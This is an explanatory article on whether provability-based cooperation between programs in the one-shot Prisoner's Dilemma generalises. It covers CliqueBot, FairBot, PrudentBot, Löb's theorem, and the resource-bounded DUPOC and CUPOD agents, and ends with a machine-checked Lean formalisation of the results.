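# Does provability-based cooperation generalise to larger games and real systems?

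## The game between programs and the disagreement about it

Provability-based cooperation is an idea from game theory and mathematical logic in which computer programs play a game for their authors, can read one another's source code before they act, and cooperate when they can prove that the other side will cooperate too. The standard setting is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had both cooperated. Programs of the right kind avoid that outcome even if they meet only once. Some researchers regard this as a curiosity about an artificial game, while others think that companies, governments and software agents already deal with one another in a roughly similar way.

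### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) describes a prosecutor who holds two accomplices in separate cells and makes each the same offer. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, both serve a token sentence on a lesser charge. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the accomplice, and confessing counts as defecting. The mathematician Albert Tucker made up the story to explain a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had studied at the RAND Corporation in early 1950, when they had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row.

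Only the order of the payoffs matters for the dilemma, but fixed numbers make the arguments easier to check. Row's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Row defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is better for Row in both cases, so it *dominates* cooperating. Row can work this out from its own payoffs, without knowing how Column thinks. The game is symmetric, so defecting dominates for Column too. Two players who reason this way get 1 each, but they would get 2 each if they both cooperated.

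Game theorists describe the same fact in terms of *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium of this game. A player who switches away from it drops from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player can go from 2 to 3 by defecting. If one player cooperates and the other defects, the cooperator can go from 0 to 1 by defecting, so that is not an equilibrium either.

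In this reasoning, Row assumes that Column's move stays fixed when Row considers switching from cooperation to defection, because Column cannot see the switch and respond to it. The results about programs all come from dropping that assumption.

### Programs in place of moves

In a *program game*, each player writes a computer program to choose their move and submits it without having seen the other player's program. A computer then runs each program with the other's source code as input. Each program returns an action, cooperate or defect, and the players receive the payoffs that the Prisoner's Dilemma assigns to those actions. The Prisoner's Dilemma is the *base game* here, but any other game could take its place.

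Tennenholtz, in *Program Equilibrium*, traced the idea to John von Neumann's observation in the 1940s that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. Tennenholtz's example has two programmers who must each decide whether to open private disk space to public use. Each would like the other's space while keeping their own, which makes it a Prisoner's Dilemma. Submitting programs changes this game only because a program can make its action depend on the other program's text, in any way its author likes. Caspar Oesterheld, who studies such games at Carnegie Mellon University, gave a deliberately silly example in a 2026 interview with Filan, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, of a program that cooperates if the fifth character of its opponent's code is an "a". There is no reason to submit that program, but the rules allow it. Programs must always finish,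 which Tennenholtz guaranteed by using a small programming language without loops.

A *program equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium of the program game. Write U₁(p₁, p₂) for the payoff that player 1 receives when the players submit programs p₁ and p₂, and U₂(p₁, p₂) for player 2's. The pair (p₁, p₂) is a program equilibrium if, for every alternative program p₁′ or p₂′,

U₁(p₁′, p₂) ≤ U₁(p₁, p₂) and U₂(p₁, p₂′) ≤ U₂(p₁, p₂).

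The players in this definition are the programs' authors, who weigh the payoffs. The programs need not calculate anything about payoffs, and the simplest cooperative program does not.

### A program that cooperates with its copies

That program cooperates if the opponent's source code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues called it CliqueBot in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*. It needs access to its own text, which it can get through a standard programming trick called quining. The program stores a template of itself with a blank in it, then rebuilds the full text by inserting the template into that blank. This avoids storing a full quotation of itself, which would need to contain another quotation, and so on.

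Suppose both players submit CliqueBot. Each program finds that the texts match and cooperates, so each player gets 2. If player 2 instead submits a program with a different text, CliqueBot finds a mismatch and defects, so player 2 gets at most 1. For example, player 2 gets 1 with DefectBot, which always defects, and 0 with CooperateBot, which always cooperates. The same holds for player 1, so neither player can gain by switching programs, and the pair is a program equilibrium in which both sides cooperate.

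No program can get the temptation payoff of 3 against CliqueBot. A player gets that payoff only by defecting against a cooperator, and CliqueBot cooperates only with exact copies of itself, which cooperate back. LaVictoire and colleagues call a program *unexploitable* if it never cooperates with a program that defects against it. In the base game, a player could defect without changing the other player's action. In the program game, an author who replaces a cooperating program with a defecting one changes the text that the opponent reads, and so changes the opponent's action in the same round. This deters defection without repeated play or an outside enforcer.

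Mutual defection is still an equilibrium. If both players submit DefectBot, neither can do better by submitting something else, because any program that faces DefectBot gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. The program game therefore has a cooperative equilibrium in addition to the old one, and the players cannot tell from the definition of equilibrium which of the two to expect.

Several people found this construction independently. R. Preston McAfee stated it in 1984 as a formula of recursion theory, the branch of logic that studies what is computable. Howard (1988) wrote it as a program in BASIC. Ariel Rubinstein discussed the setting in a 1998 book, and in 2004 Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" and a folk theorem that extends the method to every finite game. Ken Binmore proposed in 1987 that players could exchange numbers encoding their programs before a game begins,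 but he still held that cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma was irrational.

Howard had started from an older argument that two fully rational players in the same situation must reason alike. Each can then conclude that the other will make the same choice, and so should cooperate. The weak point is the assumption that rational players must reason alike, since they may have different aims or different ways of reaching decisions. CliqueBot doesn't need this assumption, because it checks whether the other program is identical to itself.

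### One extra space

Requiring identical text is also the program's flaw. Suppose two authors have the same idea, but one types an extra space. The space doesn't change how the program runs, but the files are no longer identical, so both programs defect and the authors get 1 each, even though both meant to cooperate. In Oesterheld's other example, one author writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and the other writes "if the programs are different, defect, else cooperate". These rules are equivalent, but the programs defect against each other because their texts differ. LaVictoire and colleagues observe that the original versions, Howard's in BASIC and McAfee's in recursion theory, would also fail to cooperate if someone fed both to a suitable interpreter.

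The mismatched pair is not an equilibrium, since either author would gain by adopting the other's text. But if both do so at once, they swap texts and the programs still do not match, so the authors have to agree beforehand on one exact file. They can sometimes do this by talking, but agreeing on every character is hard when they write at different times or when the programs have many other jobs besides this game. LaVictoire and colleagues compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques.

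The obvious repairs help only a little. A programmer can add a list of approved opponents, but must then anticipate every program worth cooperating with and check that each one will cooperate with the program with the list added. Alternatively, the program could run the opponent's code and copy whatever it does. But if two such programs meet, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on, so neither ever returns an answer.

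*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014), by the same six researchers as LaVictoire's paper, constructed programs that use proofs to cooperate without needing identical source code. The central one, FairBot, cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it. A stray space or a reversed test does not affect what a program provably does, so it should not affect FairBot's decision.

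"Robust" in that title is an informal word. A pair of CliqueBots meets the definition of program equilibrium just as a pair of FairBots does. Oesterheld says that researchers in the field prefer the FairBot kind but have mostly left that preference as an intuition. He recalls a game theorist at a conference poster who found it strange that nobody had turned it into a formal solution concept. So a proof that a pair of programs is in equilibrium doesn't show how much luck or prior agreement the programmers would need to arrive at it.

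### Isolated result or limiting case

One objection to this whole line of work is that it answers a question nobody faces in ordinary life. Game theory normally assumes that players know the rules and each other's payoffs but have no access to each other's reasoning. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma* made this point and added that people and institutions cannot share source code. Even a software agent that can share its code might show a fake. On this view, letting the players read each other's code replaces the Prisoner's Dilemma with a different game and leaves the answer to the original unchanged. LaVictoire and colleagues concede much of this. They call the perfectly reliable exchange of source code artificial and add that the computations might be intractably long. They answer "no, not yet" to the question of whether their theorems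 imply that intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in one-shot dilemmas.

Defenders reply that complete ignorance of the other player is an idealisation too. Agents who deal with one another normally know something about how the other side decides. LaVictoire and colleagues present readable source code as the limiting case of such knowledge, and start there because the mathematics is clean. Oesterheld points out that institutions have constitutions and published laws, and sometimes adopt rules that work much like a line of code, such as refusing to negotiate with terrorists. He also expects people to delegate more decisions to AI systems, whose owners could publish the code. A charity, for example, might publish the program that allocates its donations. *Reasons to think Lobian Cooperation is important*, another LessWrong post, goes further and suggests it is plausible that much real-world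 cooperation is already an approximate form of the proof-based kind, but does not demonstrate this.

### Three meanings of "generalise"

The two sides are partly talking past each other, because "does it generalise?" runs together three questions that need different kinds of evidence.

One question, which can be settled by proof, is whether a cooperative equilibrium still exists when the base game has more actions, rounds or players. CliqueBot does well by this standard because Tennenholtz's theorem covers any finite number of players. But existence is a weak property, because in the Prisoner's Dilemma mutual defection is also an equilibrium, and the cooperative one can depend on the two programs' source code being identical to the last character.

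Another question is whether programs by authors who have never spoken would actually cooperate. CliqueBot fails almost completely here. Proofs can help if they cover a broad class of programs rather than one matched pair, but they cannot show which programs people would choose to write. Finding that out requires collecting programs from independent authors and running them against each other.

The proofs assume that agents can see enough of each other, that what they see is what will actually run, and that they can reason about it in the time they have. No theorem settles whether real agents meet these conditions, and the answer may well differ from one kind of agent to another. Oesterheld notes that multiple copies of the same program, such as two copies of GPT-4, are common among computers. Such copies come close to meeting CliqueBot's requirement of identical text, which two governments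 could never meet, but this does not show how either copy would fare against an unfamiliar program.

People often treat an answer to one of these questions as an answer to another. The fact that governments cannot exchange source code is not evidence against an equilibrium in a game with ten programs, and proving that the equilibrium exists gives no reason to expect ten governments to behave accordingly. FairBot was an attempt to achieve cooperation between programs whose authors have never spoken. In its original form, it relies on unlimited computing power to cooperate with unfamiliar programs.

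## How proof of cooperation produces cooperation

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, although their rule looks circular. Each program cooperates if it can prove that the other does, which seems to give the proof nowhere to start. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic published in 1955, shows that the proof exists.

### Statements about proofs

A formal system is a fixed list of axioms with fixed rules for deriving new statements. A proof is a finite series of lines, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of the rules, so a computer can check it. Barasz and colleagues mainly use Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers.

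PA can describe programs and proofs indirectly, through numbers. Kurt Gödel showed how to give every formula and every proof a number, so the claim that a formula has a proof becomes the claim that a number with certain arithmetical properties exists. Logicians write □P for "PA proves P". PA can describe what programs do in the same way, so "program X cooperates with program Y" is a statement that PA may be able to prove.

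P and □P are different statements. PA does not prove "if □P, then P" for every P, even though anyone who thinks that PA proves only true things will accept all of these conditionals. For example, when P is "0 = 1", the conditional amounts to the claim that PA never proves 0 = 1, which means that PA is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA cannot prove this if it is consistent.

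Löb's theorem settles all the other cases. If PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* traces the theorem to Leon Henkin, who asked in 1952 whether a sentence that asserts its own provability is provable. Gödel had already built a sentence that asserts its own unprovability and is true but unprovable. Löb's theorem implies that every sentence of the kind Henkin asked about is provable.

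The proof needs three facts about PA. If PA proves P, it also proves □P. PA proves that if P → Q and P both have proofs, so does Q. And PA proves that □P implies □□P. The proof also needs Gödel's diagonal lemma, which lets arithmetic sentences refer to themselves, as quining lets programs do. Suppose that PA proves □P → P.

1. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence S that PA proves equivalent to "□S → P".
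2. PA therefore proves that if S has a proof, so does "□S → P".
3. PA also proves that if S has a proof, □S has one. Together with step 2, this means that P has a proof, so PA proves □S → □P.
4. PA proves □P → P by assumption, so it proves □S → P.
5. S is equivalent to exactly that statement, so PA proves S.
6. Since PA proves S, it proves □S, and by step 4 it proves P.

### Two FairBots

Suppose two authors have written FairBot in different ways, so that nothing depends on the programs being copies. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B be "the second FairBot cooperates with the first". By FairBot's rule, A holds exactly when PA proves B, and B holds exactly when PA proves A. PA can derive both facts from the source code, and the rest of the argument also takes place inside PA:

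1. □B → A, and □A → B.
2. If □A and □B both hold, then A and B both hold.
3. □(A and B) implies □A and □B, because a proof of "A and B" gives a proof of each.
4. □(A and B) → (A and B), from steps 2 and 3.
5. A and B, by Löb's theorem.

PA therefore proves that both programs cooperate, so each FairBot finds the proof about its opponent and cooperates. Vladimir Slepnev was the first to prove this. If the programs are exact copies, A and B are the same statement and the rule reduces to "A if and only if □A". *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* points out that A is then Henkin's sentence, which asserts its own provability.

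FairBot needs only a finite proof about its opponent's code. It does not run the opponent, so it avoids the infinite regress that occurs when programs run each other. The steps above also do not trace the opponent's search step by step.

The two programs do not both defect because FairBot's rule depends on proof. The rule is "A exactly when □B", so both programs can defect only if no proof of cooperation exists, and Löb's theorem shows that one exists. If the rule were simply "A exactly when B", mutual defection would satisfy it as well as mutual cooperation. The model-checking method of van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge searches for self-consistent combinations like these, and Barasz and colleagues object that it often finds several, or none.

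There is no matching argument for defection. To prove that FairBot defects, PA would have to prove that some statement has no proof. An inconsistent system proves everything, so PA would be proving its own consistency, which it cannot do. The outcome depends on which action requires a proof. If two programs instead defected exactly when they could prove that the other defects, the same five steps would show that both defect.

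The argument depends only on what the programs do, so it also covers FairBots written in different programming languages. They can also use different proof systems, as long as both systems can prove every theorem of some common system, such as PA, in which the argument works.

### Why a defector cannot exploit FairBot

FairBot cooperates only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates. If PA is *sound*, meaning that everything it proves is true, then whenever FairBot cooperates, its opponent does too. FairBot is therefore unexploitable by any program.

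FairBot's safety depends on its proof system being sound, which is a stronger condition than being consistent. Suppose we add the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA. The new system is still consistent, because PA cannot refute that axiom. Suppose a FairBot using this system faces a program that cooperates if and only if PA proves 0 = 1. PA never proves this, so the program always defects. But the new system proves that PA is inconsistent, so it also proves that PA proves 0 = 1 and that the opponent will cooperate. FairBot finds this proof, cooperates, and gets a payoff of 0.

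According to Barasz and colleagues, a FairBot with this false axiom would still cooperate with a FairBot whose proof system includes the axiom that PA is consistent. Both systems contain PA, so both contain the proof of cooperation. A false axiom can therefore leave cooperation between FairBots intact while still letting other programs exploit the FairBot that uses it.

### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 2. It could have got 3 by defecting, because CooperateBot cooperates whatever its opponent's code is.

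LaVictoire and colleagues argue that readers who see cooperating with CooperateBot as decency, not a fault, are too quick to picture the bot as a person. Their example is someone with a cold deciding whether to go out and infect other people. The virus could in principle mutate into something worse but will not, so with suitable payoffs it acts as CooperateBot, and nobody thinks they owe it a favour in return. If a player cares about the other side's welfare, that concern belongs in the payoffs, and the game may no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma. This is a fair defence of defecting against things that cannot respond to anyone's choices. It is less persuasive when CooperateBot's author is a person who will bear the loss, unless the payoffs already include everything the players care about.

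PrudentBot adds a second test to FairBot's rule. It cooperates with X if and only if both of these hold:

- PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot.

PA+1 is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent. CooperateBot fails the second test because it cooperates with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it and gets 3. Like FairBot, PrudentBot is unexploitable because it cooperates only if it has a proof that its opponent does.

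The second test needs the stronger system because PA cannot prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA can prove that DefectBot defects, but to rule out also having a proof of the opposite, it would have to prove its own consistency. PA+1 has the consistency of PA as an axiom, so it can prove that FairBot defects. If PrudentBot used PA for both tests, it would therefore defect against FairBot and, for the same reason, against copies of itself.

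Once FairBot passes the second test, only the first is left. Each program then cooperates if it can prove that the other will, as with a pair of FairBots, so by Löb's theorem both cooperate. The same reasoning applies to two PrudentBots.

The choice of proof systems matters more for PrudentBot than for FairBot. In the discussion of the work by Barasz and colleagues, LaVictoire explained that for two PrudentBots with different systems to cooperate, the system each uses for its second test must be able to prove the consistency of the system the other uses for its first. PA+2 is PA+1 plus the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and higher systems are built the same way. A PrudentBot that uses PA and PA+1 will not cooperate with one that uses PA+1 and PA+2, because PA+1 cannot prove its own consistency. LaVictoire's remedy is to keep PA for the first test and use something like PA+100 for the second,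 which lets PrudentBot cooperate with more partners without making it less safe. Still, two programmers who both chose PrudentBot could end up defecting because of a technical choice they never discussed, much as two who chose CliqueBot could because of an extra space in one program's code.

### Computing the outcome of a match

FairBot and PrudentBot are both *modal agents*. A modal agent's action depends only on whether certain statements about its opponent are provable. The statements may concern how the opponent acts towards the agent itself or towards simpler modal agents, such as DefectBot. In symbols, with X(Y) for "X cooperates with Y" and ⊥ for a contradiction, the two rules are:

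FairBot(X) ↔ □X(FairBot)

PrudentBot(X) ↔ □X(PrudentBot) ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬X(DefectBot))

The expression ¬□⊥ says that PA is consistent. Placing it before the arrow lets PA state what PA+1 can prove.

You can find the result of a match by substituting each program's rule into the other's until a program's action is given by a formula that refers only to that action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, de Jongh and Sambin independently proved in 1975 that such a formula has exactly one solution, provided that every reference to the action is inside a box. A match between two modal agents therefore always has exactly one outcome. When FairBot plays itself, the formula is p ↔ □p, and the solution is that p is true.

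There is also a way to work out the answer by hand, based on the possible-worlds models that logicians use for provability. Picture a series of levels numbered from 0. A statement □P is true at a level if P is true at every lower level. Level 0 has nothing below it, so every boxed statement is true there, as if PA were inconsistent and proved everything. The programs' real actions are the ones that persist at all high levels. These are the first program's actions in four matches, with C for cooperate and D for defect:

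| Match | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | All higher levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C |
| FairBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot against PrudentBot | C | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | C | C | D | D |

PA can prove an action only if it is the same at every level. For PA+1, level 0 does not matter, and for PA+2, neither level 0 nor level 1 does. In the second row, FairBot's defection begins at level 1, so PA+1 can prove it and PA cannot. PrudentBot's second test relies on this fact.

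Barasz and Herreshoff wrote a program that calculates such results, and *A primer on provability logic* reports that it was efficient enough to check the examples in the paper. The calculation is hard in the worst case, but the formulas for the programs being analysed are short. This method works only for programs given as formulas of provability logic, not for arbitrary source code.

With the payoffs used earlier, and the row program's payoff first, the four programs do as follows:

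| | FairBot | PrudentBot | CooperateBot | DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| PrudentBot | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| CooperateBot | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| DefectBot | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Any pairing of FairBot and PrudentBot is a program equilibrium, because each author gets 2 and could get 3 only by exploiting the other's program, and neither program can be exploited. *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* adds that FairBot and PrudentBot form a *strong* Nash equilibrium, in which even a joint change of programs cannot make both authors better off. An author facing FairBot does as well with CooperateBot as with any other program, but CooperateBot gets 0 against PrudentBot, which gives the author a reason to submit a program that can defect.

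PrudentBot uses DefectBot as a test case, and a modal agent needs some test involving a third program if it is to provably cooperate with FairBot but defect against CooperateBot. Barasz and colleagues proved that if a modal agent considers only how opponents act towards itself, and PA proves that the agent cooperates with FairBot, then the agent must also cooperate with CooperateBot. In that situation PA can prove that FairBot will cooperate, so the agent's only test cannot distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot.

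### No best program

PrudentBot does at least as well as FairBot in every column of the table, but this does not make it the best possible program, because an opponent can reward or punish any feature of the code it reads. TrollBot, for example, cooperates with X if and only if PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot. It therefore cooperates with CooperateBot but defects against PrudentBot, because PrudentBot correctly defects against DefectBot.

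Modal agents also cannot exploit some agents that other programs can. JustBot, for example, cooperates with anything that provably cooperates with FairBot, so a program that cooperates with one exact FairBot file and defects against everything else can exploit it. No modal agent can do this, because JustBot and FairBot behave identically and modal agents respond only to behaviour. Modal agents also fail to cooperate with some versions of FairBot. For any modal agent that defects against DefectBot, there is a variant of FairBot that relies on proof systems so far up the series PA+1, PA+2 and so on that the two agents fail to cooperate.

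Barasz and colleagues consider PrudentBot good enough for the opponents one might expect to meet, and doubt that a TrollBot would arise naturally. The theorems neither support nor refute this judgement, which is about the programs people write. But Arbital's *Modal combat* concludes that these agents illustrate a few basic concepts in decision theory, and that the evidence suggests there is no deeply useful notion of a best agent.

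### What the derivation assumes

□P means that a proof of P exists, however long it is. A program that searched through every possible proof would never stop if P had none, so no computer can run FairBot as defined. LaVictoire and colleagues give their agents an oracle, an imaginary device that correctly answers whether a statement has a proof. They say that versions with a limit on proof length, such as DUPOC, behave the same way if the limits are suitable.

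The two FairBots also search for proofs of the same outcome. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation is the obvious outcome to aim for. But many games have several good outcomes that favour different players. In those games, the natural counterparts of FairBot turn the original game into a bargaining problem without showing how to solve it.

The game has only two programs, and each makes a single decision, with no earlier or later rounds. Barasz and colleagues find it much harder to imagine three programs agreeing on how to divide a prize that they lose unless a majority accepts the split.

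Finally, step 1 of the derivation comes from the source code, which must be complete and must be the code that runs. If an author displays FairBot but runs DefectBot, the opponent gets 0 even if its proof system is sound, because its valid proof describes the wrong program.

These assumptions can be relaxed one at a time. Unlimited proof search comes first, because without a limit there is no program to run.

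## Proof search with limited time and memory

DUPOC(k), short for "Defect Unless Proof Of Cooperation", is a version of FairBot that a computer can run. It looks for a proof of at most k characters that its opponent cooperates with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The number k is its *proof budget*. Only finitely many strings have k characters or fewer, so DUPOC(k) always finishes. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, wrote the program in Python, except for the proof checker.

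Like FairBot, DUPOC is unexploitable for any k if its proof system is sound, but whether it cooperates depends on k. A proof must at least contain the statement it proves, so with a budget of 10 characters DUPOC can prove nothing about any opponent and defects against all of them, including CooperateBot and its own copies. When k is large, two copies cooperate, even though the proof would seem to have to describe a proof that describes another proof, and so on, and so never fit within the budget. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what two copies would do. After around five minutes of discussion in small groups, about 95% predicted that the search would run out and the programs would defect.

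### Löb's theorem with a budget

Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length and published the final version in *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem, and a Robust Cooperation Criterion* (2019).

Write □ₖP for "P has a proof of at most k characters", and let P[k] be a statement that mentions the number k. Suppose the proof system proves that, for every k above some starting value,

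□ₖP[k] → P[k].

Then, for every k above some threshold, P[k] has a proof of at most k characters. In Critch's own, more general version, the length inside the box can be any increasing computable function of k that grows fast enough compared with the number of digits in k.

The digits matter because a proof about DUPOC(k) has to write down k. Going from a budget of a million to a budget of a billion adds three digits to each mention of k, but it gives the proof a thousand times as much room. The theorem's proof follows the ordinary proof of Löb's theorem while keeping track of lengths:

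1. Choose a length g that grows faster than the number of digits in k but far more slowly than k. Build a sentence S[k] equivalent to "if S[k] has a proof of at most g characters, then P[k]".
2. Suppose that S[k] has a proof that short. A somewhat longer proof can verify it, and putting the two together gives a proof of P[k].
3. For large k, this combined proof is still shorter than k characters, so □ₖP[k] holds. By the assumption, so does P[k].
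4. Steps 2 and 3 establish S[k] for every large k in one fixed text. Applying that text to a particular k only means filling in its digits, so S[k] does have a proof of at most g characters.
5. P[k] follows. This argument is also one fixed text plus some digits, so it fits within k characters once k is large enough.

Step 2 assumes that the proof system can check its own proofs efficiently. Critch and colleagues assume that verifying a proof inside the system takes a proof at most a constant number of times as long as the original. They also assume that the system can describe any computable function, can write k in a number of characters proportional to its number of digits, and allows abbreviations. They regard all these properties as typical of real proof systems.

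To apply the theorem to DUPOC, let P[k] be "DUPOC(k) cooperates with its copy". If P[k] has a proof of at most k characters, DUPOC finds it and cooperates, which makes P[k] true. The proof system can derive this from the source code, so the theorem's condition holds. So for every k above the threshold, both copies find a proof and cooperate. Because DUPOC is unexploitable, neither author can gain by switching programs, and the pair is a program equilibrium.

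Critch also proved cooperation between programs that are not copies of each other, provided they belong to a wider class he calls G-fair. These are roughly programs that always cooperate with an opponent whose cooperation is easy to verify. DUPOC defects against an opponent that would cooperate but whose code is too tangled for it to analyse within its budget. So DUPOC rewards programmers for making their programs easy for others to understand as well as cooperative.

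The result also holds with some randomness. Critch and colleagues describe a version of DUPOC that cooperates with probability q if it proves that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. For large k and q of at least 0.5, two such programs both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, or q² if their random choices are independent. For q = 0.9, these values are 0.8 and 0.81.

In a blog post, *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, Critch concluded that infinite computing power does not cause the strange behaviour of such programs. This seems right, but the theorem shows only that a threshold exists. Someone who wants to run DUPOC needs to know whether that threshold is a thousand characters or too large to use.

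### The mirror image

CUPOD(k), "Cooperate Unless Proof Of Defection", swaps the two actions. It searches for a proof of at most k characters that its opponent will defect against it. If it finds one, it defects; otherwise it cooperates. CUPOD defects only when it has proved that its opponent will, so it never exploits a cooperator and seems the more cooperative of the two programs.

For large k, however, two copies of CUPOD defect against each other. The bounded theorem applies as it does to DUPOC, with the actions exchanged. Increasing the budget therefore has opposite effects on the two programs. In this table, "tiny" means a budget too small to hold any relevant proof, such as 10 characters, and the actions are in the order of the programs' names:

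| Match | Tiny budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|
| DUPOC against DUPOC | D, D | C, C |
| CUPOD against CUPOD | C, C | D, D |
| DUPOC against CooperateBot | D, C | C, C |
| CUPOD against DefectBot | C, D | D, D |

Two CUPODs with tiny budgets cooperate and get 2 each, because neither can prove what the other will do. With larger budgets, they both defect and get 1 each. More reasoning about the opponent therefore doesn't always favour cooperation.

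### What a blind search costs

The search function that Critch and colleagues wrote goes through strings of printable characters, of which Python defines 100, in alphabetical order. There are about 1.01 × 100ᵏ strings of at most k characters. Even for k = 10, that is about 10²⁰ strings, which would take about 3,200 years to check at a billion per second.

Ten characters are not enough to write the statement DUPOC tries to prove, which takes up 24 characters in Critch and colleagues' code. There are about 10⁴⁸ strings of up to that length, and checking them at the same speed would take about 3 × 10³¹ years. The proof itself would be much longer. To be sure of having enough room to prove that DefectBot always defects, Critch and colleagues suggest a budget of a billion characters, or around 200,000 pages. They expect a hardworking undergraduate could write this proof out by hand, so the difficulty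 lies in finding it by exhaustive search.

Oesterheld objected in 2019 that proof-based cooperation could require too much computation to be practical, and proposed programs that simulate each other as a less demanding alternative. Critch and colleagues agree that their search is terribly inefficient, but reply that the theorem holds whatever order a program tries candidate proofs in. If both copies of DUPOC start with the proof of their mutual cooperation, they cooperate within a fraction of a second. For programs that are less alike, Critch and colleagues point to proof assistants such as HOL and Coq, which use rules of thumb to search where proofs are likely to be.

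The reply is correct, but storing the proof loses much of the benefit that proofs were supposed to provide. The stored proof is about two copies of one program, so an author who puts it at the front of the search must already know what kind of opponent to expect. Writing CliqueBot required the same kind of knowledge. If the other author has written the program differently, the stored proof may not apply, in which case DUPOC must again search through 10⁴⁸ or more strings.

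DUPOC still depends less on prior agreement than CliqueBot does. Programmers could share a proof template with gaps for the two programs' code, so that DUPOC would only have to verify that the opponent's code fits. An opponent could also include a suggested proof in its source code. DUPOC can safely try any suggestion because its checker rejects invalid proofs. The programmers wouldn't have to agree on every character of a file, but they would need a common proof language and a common idea of where to look for a proof. Critch and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off between how freely the implementations can vary and how quickly the programs can verify each other. They conjecture that two DUPOCs could run and cooperate on an ordinary computer, but leave open how different the two could be.

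A good search order also doesn't shorten a search that fails. When DUPOC meets DefectBot, no proof of cooperation exists, so DUPOC must check every string up to its budget before it defects. A practical version would stop early. That is safe for DUPOC, which defects by default, but CUPOD would then cooperate with opponents whose defection a longer search would have proved.

### DUPOC against CUPOD

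In 2022, Critch and colleagues conjectured, but could not prove, that DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates when the two programs meet. They listed this as the third of ten open problems. Each program is the other with the two actions exchanged, but an argument from symmetry may fail because both use the same proof checker, and nothing guarantees that it treats the letters C and D alike. For example, a statement about defection could have a slightly longer proof than the matching statement about cooperation, and with a fixed budget that difference could decide the outcome.

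Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, solved the problem by specifying a proof system in which the symmetry is exact. Critch and colleagues had listed the properties they needed from a proof system but had not specified one. Duclaux and colleagues start from Peano Arithmetic and add two symbols, one for each action. They also add one axiom, in both of its mirror-image forms, under which one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. Each symbol in a proof adds one to its length.

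Exchanging the two action symbols throughout any proof in this system gives another valid proof of the same length, because the axioms of arithmetic do not mention the symbols and the exchange turns the new axiom into its mirror image. However, a statement can refer to a program only through a number, and exchanging the symbols leaves ordinary numbers unchanged. Duclaux and colleagues therefore write each program's name as a formula containing the action symbols, so that the exchange turns the name of DUPOC into the name of CUPOD.

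With equal budgets, the match then works out as follows:

1. DUPOC looks for a proof that CUPOD cooperates with it. CUPOD looks for a proof that DUPOC defects against it.
2. Each of these statements becomes the other when the actions and the programs are exchanged. If one has a proof of at most k symbols, so does the other, and the two searches succeed or fail together.
3. If both succeeded, DUPOC would cooperate while CUPOD defected. This is impossible, because DUPOC is unexploitable.
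4. Both searches therefore fail. DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates.

This holds at every budget. With the payoffs used earlier, DUPOC gets 3 and CUPOD gets 0, so CUPOD is exploited even though it never exploits anyone. The proof confirms the 2022 conjecture for this system. A system in which one action takes more symbols to write than the other would need a separate argument.

### Machine-checked outcomes

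Duclaux and colleagues also formalised their theory in Lean, a programming language for mathematics in which a small core program checks every step of a proof. The code has about 159,000 lines and around 11,000 theorems and lemmas. Language models from Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable families wrote most of it over about two months, following definitions and an overall design by the human researchers. Lean checks the proofs, so readers don't have to trust the models. They still have to trust an existing Lean library for mathematical logic and ten definitions of things like proof length, because Lean would also accept a correct proof about the wrong definition.

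About 96,000 of the lines establish one fact, that the system can verify its own proofs with limited resources. Critch and colleagues had assumed that the resources needed are proportional to the length of the proof. Duclaux and colleagues prove only that they grow no faster than a polynomial of degree 16. This much weaker bound is enough because the bounded theorem only needs it for proofs that are tiny compared with k.

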